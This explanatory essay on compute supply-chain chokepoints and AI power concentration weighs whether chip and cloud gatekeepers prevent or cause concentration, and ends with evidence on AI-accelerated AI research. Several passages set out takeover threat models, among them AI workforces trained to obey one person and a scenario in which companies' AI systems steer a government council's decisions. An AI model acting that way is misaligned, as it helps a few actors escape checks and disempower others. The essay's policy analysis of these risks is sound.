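# Compute Gatekeeping and the Concentration of Power in AI

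## What compute gatekeepers control and what concentrated power means

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Compute gatekeeping means granting, refusing or setting conditions on access to large amounts of it. A few companies and governments can do this, and people who worry about AI concentrating power disagree about whether these gatekeepers are the problem or protect against a worse one.

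Vipra and Myers West's *Computational Power and AI*, a 2023 guide from the AI Now Institute, calls the supply of compute "profoundly monopolized at key points" and warns that it strengthens firms that already dominate the technology industry. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives more space to the danger that the first developer to automate AI research could pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. Anyone worried about that danger has a reason to want gatekeepers, because without them power might concentrate in the hands of whichever lab or state first builds transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did.

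Both fears turn on what a gatekeeper can actually stop, which varies a good deal along the supply chain.

### From lithography machine to AI model

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuit patterns on AI chips. If ASML stopped selling them, factories could keep using the machines they have, at least while spare parts lasted, but nobody could add leading-edge capacity in the usual way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) mentions an argument that substitutes for EUV could produce high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and the US Congress is considering a bill that would give the US government a say in them too.

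The machines go to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Among companies that only make chips for others, TSMC, which is in Taiwan and under Taiwanese jurisdiction, had a 72.5% market share in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, puts its share of the most advanced chips closer to 90%. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory into one unit. A refusal by TSMC to make chips would stop production of Nvidia's chips and most competing chips.

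Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, make essentially all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. All three are effectively sold out, and the research group Epoch AI cites reports that customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. AI companies could therefore respond to a small drop in processor output by outbidding phone makers for what remained, but after a small drop in memory output they would be bidding almost entirely against each other.

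The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips and had 83% of the market by value in early 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. AMD is its main rival among firms that sell chips to others. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips for their own data centres, as do Alibaba and Huawei in China (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). The US and Chinese governments each have authority over their own country's designers. A customer refused by Nvidia would lose access to most of the chip market and to the software that most AI engineers know. Google could carry on because it has its own chips, but a start-up probably couldn't.

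Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These three, along with Meta and Oracle, are known as hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies. All five are American and subject to American law. ASML or TSMC can stop new chips from being made, whereas a cloud provider can cut off chips that a developer is already using. The developer can then try another provider, if one has room. Developers can in turn refuse people access to their finished models, but by then the compute has already been used to train them.

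Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares concentration across these stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market, and ranges from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US agencies treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

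| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of leading AI models | largest firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

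Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, but the leading supplier's 86% share alone puts it at about 7,400 or higher. Some of the lower scores are rough, because the cloud figure uses revenue as a stand-in for installed compute and the model figure comes from a single platform that routes requests to different providers. Still, concentration falls sharply enough from the early stages to the later ones that the pattern would hold despite a fair amount of error. Several of the early stages are chokepoints, where there are so few suppliers that one of them can cut off everyone downstream. Cloud and models, which get most of the public attention, look like fairly ordinary markets by comparison.

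### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

According to Sastry and colleagues, concentrated supply is one of four properties that make compute easier to govern than the data, algorithms and talent that also go into AI. New suppliers can't appear quickly, since EUV lithography alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Compute is also detectable because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, usually in one place, that draw power on an industrial scale. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon had announced would use more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellite images can reveal most buildings of this size, but they can't show what is running inside, and a determined government could build underground.

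Compute is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip busy with one company's work also can't do another's at the same time. By contrast, once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

Finally, compute can be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but nobody has a comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

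These properties hold best at the frontier. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that any given capability requires, so gatekeepers gradually have less control over older capabilities. But as long as extra compute keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will need a great deal of it, and Sastry and colleagues base their argument on this need.

They also warn that more central authority over compute means more central control over a resource on which economies and politics increasingly depend, and that corporations may try to capture that authority for their own ends. Access to compute can be denied to a political opponent as easily as to a reckless developer. In 2024 they judged that control over computation was still fairly widely distributed, though the supply of AI chips was not, and that compute providers did not seem to be using their leverage for political purposes.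 This is mildly reassuring at best, because restraint while the stakes were lower is weak evidence of how the same firms would behave once compute matters much more.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and two colleagues summarize a paper they wrote with fifteen others. They note that several of their co-authors work at OpenAI, and they call suspicion of bias "healthy". Their proposed safeguards include leaving small-scale computing alone, giving courts the power to review decisions, and protecting whistleblowers. The last two give outsiders some means of stopping a gatekeeper, and whether power has become concentrated depends heavily on whether such means exist.

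### What counts as concentrated power

Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They define AI-driven concentration of power as extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models help users who want to shift power, cites this definition. 80,000 Hours have a simpler one, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future.

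Both definitions describe the final stage of concentration, and gatekeeping could do a lot of damage well before then. A definition that allows for degrees is more useful for comparing worlds with and without gatekeeping. Power is concentrated when few actors can decide important matters and others can't stop or replace them. Concentration gets worse as the actors become fewer, the matters become more important, or the actors become harder to stop or replace.

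People arguing about compute often confuse four things that this definition separates. A company may own a large share of the world's compute. It may be able to refuse compute to others. It may be able to act without any court, regulator, rival or customer being able to stop it. It may also keep its position because nobody can remove it or build a substitute. Any of these can occur without the others. Only the last two appear directly in the definition. A large share of compute and the ability to refuse it are ways to gain power over important decisions, but they often fail to provide it.

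Shares also depend on who counts as one actor. Akimitsu's index for the organisations that produce leading AI models is around 500 when each organisation counts separately, but about 5,500 when they are grouped by country, with nearly everything in the United States and China (the 2026 figure covers only part of the year). If a government can direct all the firms on its territory, the higher number is the one to worry about; otherwise, the lower one is closer to the truth.

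Suppose a chipmaker has 85% of the market and a legal duty to sell to all customers on equal terms. Vipra and Myers West mention nondiscrimination rules like this as a tool that governments have used against monopolies over critical infrastructure. The chipmaker would grow rich, and it may spend some of the money on lobbying, but it couldn't decide who gets to build AI. When orders exceed supply, though, as they do now for memory, somebody has to decide who waits, and in a fast-moving field a year's wait may be nearly as bad as a refusal. The duty would therefore have to cover the order in which customers are served as well as the price, and whoever supervised that order would hold some of the power that the law took from the chipmaker.

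Suppose a small supplier owns no compute and has very low sales, but makes a cheap part that nobody else can make. Akimitsu shows why the part's price doesn't matter much. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. If the part makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by 0.1%, but withholding it stops production.

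Gallium comes close to this case, except that the supplier is a state. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024, after which prices outside China rose sharply. This control gives China leverage, but it may not last. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium only because Chinese gallium was cheaper, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current production. Other countries could replace China as a supplier within some years if they were willing to pay for the plants.

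Neither supplier's position is enough on its own to concentrate power. The chipmaker can't refuse anyone. The maker of the irreplaceable part can, but if its own government can order it to sell, the government can stop it. If no government could do that and a substitute would take twenty years, the small firm would fit the definition despite its size. ASML is between these cases because it would be extremely hard to replace but needs permission to export. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that handing decisions to AI systems doesn't by itself disempower people who keep real decision rights, alternatives, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

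### Public and private gatekeeping

Who can stop a gatekeeper depends heavily on whether the gatekeeper is a government or a firm. In public gatekeeping, a state uses the law to require a licence to export chips or chipmaking machines, or to limit who may use large amounts of compute. In private gatekeeping, a firm chooses its customers. Firms can also restrict access without openly refusing anyone, by rationing scarce capacity, writing restrictive licences or changing the interfaces on which customers' software depends, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026).

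Voters and courts can restrain a democratic government, but a foreign company that is refused a licence usually has little recourse to either. Customers can leave a firm for a competitor, where there is one, and competition authorities can intervene. But Akimitsu argues that these authorities have the most reach over clouds and models, where concentration is lowest. Merger review cannot create a second maker of EUV machines or open a foreign state's refineries. For those stages, governments' tools are subsidies for new suppliers and export controls, which are themselves a form of gatekeeping.

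A cross-border sale ordinarily needs the consent of both the state and the company. The company can't sell without an export licence, but having one doesn't oblige it to sell. If the state can compel the company, however, the state is in effect the only gatekeeper. The two can also be given separate roles by design. Sastry and colleagues discuss an arrangement in which regulators decide who may use large amounts of cloud compute and the cloud companies carry out the decision, partly because companies deciding for themselves would have a profit motive to let too many customers through.

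States can disagree about who may veto a sale. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that it lobbied Washington against a bill to let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). By November the Dutch government was calling the reach of the bill, the MATCH Act, unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might end up unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the bill passes, the United States could block a sale that ASML wants to make and the Dutch government has permitted.

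## The argument that power would pool without compute controls

Spelled out, the case for compute gatekeepers as protection against a worse concentration of power rests on five premises about them and the front-runner, meaning the lab or state whose AI is the most capable at a given time:

1. The first lab or state to build transformative AI will pull away from its rivals.
2. Its lead will become power that nobody else can check.
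3. Nothing else, such as competition, open models or the law, will stop this in time.
4. Compute gatekeepers would restrain the front-runner.
5. The gatekeepers' own power would be less concentrated than the power they prevent.

If all five claims are true, compute gatekeeping leaves power less concentrated than it would otherwise be. Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. The list combines claims from several authors, most of whom hold only some of them, often for other reasons.

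### Who holds which premises

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues for premises 1 and 2. Once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could use it to improve its own systems much faster than its rivals improve theirs. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of such a system. This lead could turn into political power because someone could train an AI workforce to obey one person. Today even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order.

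Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which AI advances so quickly that whoever builds AGI first gets to decide the world's future. The winner could hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo holds a version of premise 2 that doesn't require a single winner. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. Five evenly matched companies could leave everybody else powerless, and a gatekeeper who watched only for a runaway leader would miss this concentration of power.

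80,000 Hours accept premise 3 only as a risk. They think power might stay distributed by default, since automating AI research may speed it up less than expected and most powerful people would fight to keep what they have, but they worry that society may not have enough time to adapt. Uncertainty about the premises also makes the conclusion less certain. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think it only about 33% likely that all five are true.

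Premise 4 has many supporters, though most want to prevent catastrophes rather than spread power. Sastry and colleagues think governments could use developers' need for compute to regulate the few that build the most capable models. Keep The Future Human, a proposal for preventing uncontrolled AI, calls for hard limits on the computing power of AI systems, enforced through law and hardware.

The least-discussed claim is that gatekeepers would have less concentrated power than the front-runner. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) comes closest to defending both this claim and the argument as a whole. He proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and deny chips and cloud computing to states that undermine the arrangement. The coalition's members contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could probably hurt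 a state by cutting it off. He also suggests procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states".

O'Keefe does say that AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, but he means that the first countries would take most of the wealth and leave others unable to catch up, which is a milder fear than that of a coup. On a Lawfare podcast, he called the allies' leverage an "extraordinary power" and said he thought his proposed use of it would be legitimate.

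The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that building the world's AI infrastructure is too big a job for any one democracy, including the United States. This is a practical reason to expect several states to be involved, which slightly supports premise 5. But a country can need its allies' electricity and factories without giving them any say over what it builds.

### Why one scheme has to satisfy every premise

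It is easy to switch schemes partway through the argument. Export controls on chips bound for China look fairly good on premise 5, because the United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese help to enforce them fully. But if the front-runner is an American lab, they don't restrain it at all, and they may protect it from Chinese competition. A US licence for large training runs would restrain an American lab, but the government granting the licence might want the lab's AI for itself. Export controls therefore do better on premise 5 and the licence does better on premise 4, which doesn't show that any one scheme does well on both.

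The earlier premises also have to be about the same actor as premise 4. If premises 1 to 3 are about an American company, premise 4 has to be about restraining that company without promoting whoever was in second place. 80,000 Hours points out that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

Even within a single scheme, premises 4 and 5 are in tension, because any control strong enough to stop the leading developer gives great power to whoever runs it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would require monitoring of every set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Amazon's announced cluster of 20,000 H100s is 1,250 times that size. National authorities would have to find and secure all such chips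 within their borders, and international inspectors would check that they had. Whoever controlled that system could halt almost any serious AI project in the world.

Sastry and colleagues discuss a gentler scheme with the same difficulty. In their "compute reserve", governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips and then sell or lease them at whatever pace they considered safe. In one illustration, buyers receive half of what they ordered and the reserve keeps the rest for at least six months. The reserve could slow a front-runner, but Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it might also give excessive power to its member states or to the individual policymakers who run it.

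An obvious response is to divide control over access to compute. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would start a large job only after several parties, such as regulators, auditors or an international body, had all signed it cryptographically. Nuclear weapons have similar locks that need more than one authorised person to open. Sastry and colleagues note that shared control could diffuse power, because nobody could go ahead alone, but could also give enormous power to everyone with a veto. Both points seem right, since a government with a veto couldn't start a training run by itself but could demand major concessions for its signature, or refuse every lab except its own country's and provoke other governments to do the same.

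Premises 4 and 5 can still both be true. The power to stop a training run is smaller than the power that comes from owning the resulting AI, particularly if several parties share the decision and a court can overrule them. Gatekeeping works best if the gatekeepers aren't competing to build frontier AI themselves, since a competitor that can stop all the others has nearly won. ASML and TSMC don't build frontier models, but Google does, and the US government may eventually want its own.

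Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the tools a treaty would most need, including meters and locks built into the chips, are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment. Even if chip firms had started in January 2026, the tools would not be common until mid-2031 at the earliest. Until then, gatekeepers would have to rely mostly on export licences and cloud providers' records, which are easier for one state or firm to control alone.

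### The argument that controls create the concentration

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thinks that controls would bring about the very outcome that their supporters fear. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was responding to proposals to license the developers of the most capable models, but he applies the same reasoning to limits on compute. His argument goes roughly as follows:

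1. Controls would leave only a few people with full access to the most powerful AI.
2. Those people would have far more power than everyone else, and could use their AI to build better AI.
3. Anyone who wanted power would therefore try to take over the companies with access and the bodies that grant it.
4. Without controls, access would spread widely enough for people to protect themselves from one another.

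Howard's argument implies that controls would make power more concentrated. AI models, like computers, are general-purpose, so nobody can guarantee that a person with full access won't misuse one. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to limit the public to a narrow service such as a chatbot, while people inside the company can still retrain the model, study its internal workings and change them. Under licensing, an unelected board would decide who else could have this access, and Howard thinks the board might become the most powerful group in the world.

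He objects mainly to licensing in a world where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is also where supporters of controls most want them. He even accepts a feedback loop much like the one behind premise 1, but expects the controls to determine who benefits from it. If progress stalls instead, he says, licensing would be unnecessary and might let some firms capture a fairly valuable market, which "we can live with".

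Howard also calls attempts to control AI "pointless and ineffective", which seems to conflict with the claim that they would transform the distribution of power. Both claims could be true if law-abiding developers obey the controls while criminals and spies steal the models. But the more easily the stolen copies spread, the less exclusive the licensed companies' power would be.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a much less dramatic view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue against nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on hardware. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and improving algorithms and falling hardware costs keep making it cheaper to do so, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures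 to enforce the limits. Nonproliferation would also leave fewer competing models, and a flaw in one could affect everything built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and they call the tension between the two kinds of danger "inescapable". They would rather have several regulators, ideally in competition, than one in charge of everything. This partly resembles distributed gatekeeping, in which several firms and states make separate decisions about access and none controls it alone. Competing regulators would be less likely to abuse their power, but a front-runner could look for the most lenient one.

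In their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they worry less about chip export controls, which they call "a modest intervention". They still doubt that such controls keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To do better, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and then license new releases.

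The faster AI improves, the less reassuring a gap of a few months is. At today's pace, a rival three months behind is still a serious competitor. If AI research became ten times faster, the same three months would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on the speed of AI progress to rule out anything so sudden, but AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this.

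Andy Konwinski's objection, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), is that an institution that controls access to the frontier can start to see itself as the frontier's governor. He discusses an episode in which Anthropic altered a model's behaviour without informing users and reversed course after researchers complained. A licensing board or a chipmaker might well come to see itself the same way. But Anthropic was acting as the developer of a leading model, so the episode is at least as good a reason to worry about front-runners as about compute gatekeepers.

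Both sides can accept that a lead in AI may help whoever holds it to extend it. They disagree about what would happen if nobody controlled compute, partly because they disagree about what "without controls" means.

### What "without controls" means

Whether a compute control concentrates power depends on what would happen without it. Suppose five countries with essential parts of the chip supply chain agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size unless three of them approve, and that they can enforce this. The agreement concentrates power if power would have been more widely spread without it.

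In one possible baseline, governments don't control who gets chips, so chipmakers and cloud providers ration the limited supply instead. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, and new factories take years to build. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that compute is privately controlled by default and shared only as an exception, because it is so easy to meter and withhold.

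The five-country agreement adds a public check to the private rationing of compute, which happens with or without the agreement. A lab rich enough to outbid everyone for chips would still need three governments to approve its largest models. Power would therefore probably be less concentrated than under private rationing alone, unless the governments approved whatever the richest lab wanted and turned down its smaller rivals. In that case, the agreement would protect the richest lab's lead.

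In another baseline, a state takes over the labs and runs a single project. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a nine-seat council. The leading company gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, executives at that company and another AI company could seize control of the council, but they don't need to because their systems already steer its decisions.

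Forethought's publications differ on centralisation. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively judges that merging the West's leading projects would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. *An international project to develop AGI* favours a project run by several countries, but without much confidence, partly because such a project might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. Private development under rules about who may train large models is close to what supporters of compute gatekeeping want, so even this case for centralisation allows that something like gatekeeping may spread power more.

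If one government would otherwise make every important decision, requiring it to win over two others would be an enormous improvement. But enforcement is least credible in that case, because the government running the project would be one of the five governments or powerful enough to ignore them. O'Keefe admits that his plan probably works best if private companies do most frontier development, because states may be less willing to regulate themselves. Controls could even make a takeover easier, because the government would already know where the chips were and who was using them.

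Howard's preferred baseline is wide diffusion, in which hundreds of universities, companies and governments would have models near the frontier and enough chips to use them well. On that baseline, Premise 3 is false, because something other than compute controls keeps power spread out. The five-country agreement would force all these institutions to ask a handful of governments for permission, which would make power more concentrated even if those governments behaved well.

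But models can spread without chips. If two organisations download the same open-weight model and one can run a million copies while the other can run ten, they are far from equally powerful. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) doubts that even the models will spread, since AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, unlike the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more distributed. If only the models spread, the result looks much like private rationing. Spreading the chips as well may take a gatekeeper. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving some existing computing capacity for poorer countries at subsidised prices, and somebody would have to make the owners provide it.

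The baseline can also change after governments adopt a scheme. Controls introduced while several labs are a few months apart might concentrate power at first, and become worth having only if one lab pulled far ahead or a government took over the labs. Waiting until that happened would avoid the early concentration, but by then the leading lab or the government might be strong enough to block the controls.

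## Whether the first builder would pull away and gain lasting power

The first premise, that whoever builds transformative AI first will pull away from everyone else, depends mostly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next, more capable generation of AI. A better model speeds up its developer's researchers, who finish the next model sooner, and that model speeds them up again. Some people reserve the term for the end point of this process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and the company writes, "We are not there yet". The earlier stages have clearly begun. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, although the amount of code is a poor measure of how much the models are improving.

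### Why a three-month lead could become more valuable

As well as making a fixed lead worth more, faster research can lengthen it, if the leader speeds up before its rivals do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can handle, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the task length at which models succeed half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If the doubling time is d months and the lead is L months, the leader can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the follower can. At today's pace, a developer with a three-month lead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival can, so when the leader reaches 27 hours, the rival is at about 15. If the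 doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would let the leader handle tasks 8 times as long, and the rival would be at a little over three hours.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months | Doubling every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 | 64 |
| 12 months | 10 | about 100 | about 4,100 |

These ratios don't translate directly into power. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long as another isn't eight times as useful, and the two might be equally good at answering customers' emails. But the leader's model may be able to do some jobs that the follower's can't, such as inventing a better training method or breaking into a well-defended network. The wider the gap, the more of these jobs there are likely to be.

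The second effect, a lead that gets longer, could matter more. Suppose two labs start three months apart and only the leader doubles its pace. Over the next year the leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower makes one, so the gap grows from three months' worth to fifteen. If both had doubled their pace, the gap would have stayed at three months' worth. The growth of the lead therefore depends heavily on whether rivals get the same research help. A lab that sells its best model speeds up its competitors' researchers along with its own, and keeps only the advantage of whatever it holds back.

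### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

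The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found the score growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that the acceleration was not due to faster growth in training compute.

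When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 years of old-pace progress per year to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic is gaining half a year of old-pace progress on the field every year, but METR offered two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low and that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either would make the comparison between companies hard to trust, so the assessment is much better evidence that AI speeds up AI research than that one lab is pulling ahead.

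Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. But METR disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing and took no payment for the work.

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's research work is plausibly the reason. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did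 not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

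Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, argues that AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithms, where better algorithms get more out of each chip. Training compute was growing no faster than before, so the whole acceleration had to come from better algorithms. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before if the two had previously contributed equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms had contributed two thirds of the growth.

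Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need compute. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each input. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast with no extra compute would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her rough guess is that it would take ten times as much labour today. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

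If she is right, a tenfold increase in research labour only doubled the pace of progress. But AI labour could keep growing long after a company had run out of people to hire. On the same model, a hundredfold increase would make algorithms improve about ten times as fast, at least until the easy ideas ran out.

### What could hold a front-runner back

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, describes recursive self-improvement as a loop in which better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with compute held fixed. In a toy version of the loop, if each gain in capability leads to a further gain half as large, the total gain approaches twice the initial one and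 progress peters out. If each gain leads to a slightly larger one, progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it.

The need for compute to run experiments is the most obvious thing that could stop progress from accelerating. A lab with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and it can't copy chips as it can copy the researchers. On the strictest version of this view, extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute, and Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules that out. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. The benefits of some algorithms may also appear only in larger training runs, so a lab that couldn't make its runs larger might never discover them. He concludes that whether progress would accelerate "could go either way", but that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times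 faster even if it didn't accelerate after that.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is evidence against an early end to the acceleration, but it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

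The more compute limits the loop, the less likely a front-runner is to pull away, and the more a gatekeeper could do to slow it down. If labour alone were enough to drive the loop, a front-runner would be more likely to pull away, and refusing it new chips might come too late to stop it.

Research also takes judgement, which AI companies have found harder to train into models than coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In one of METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm. A lab whose AI does everything except choose directions could still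 move very fast, but its pace would be limited by how quickly a few people could choose them.

Rivals can also copy the leader by hiring its staff, stealing its models or learning from the models it sells. Anthropic explained its redactions by saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its methods would be very useful to a competitor. Diminishing returns also help followers, because the leader has to find new ideas while they can use its old ones. However, copying gets harder if the leader stops selling its best models and uses them only for its own research. A rival that steals a method also still needs chips to use it, and chips may be scarcer than methods.

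A front-runner might choose to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, mentions that Anthropic is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. At the current pace, task length grows by only about 9% in 14 days, and the wait would set Anthropic back by less than that because its researchers could keep using the previous model.

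AI companies mostly have an incentive to keep a lead. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this will not give up much of a lead voluntarily.

### How far apart the developers are

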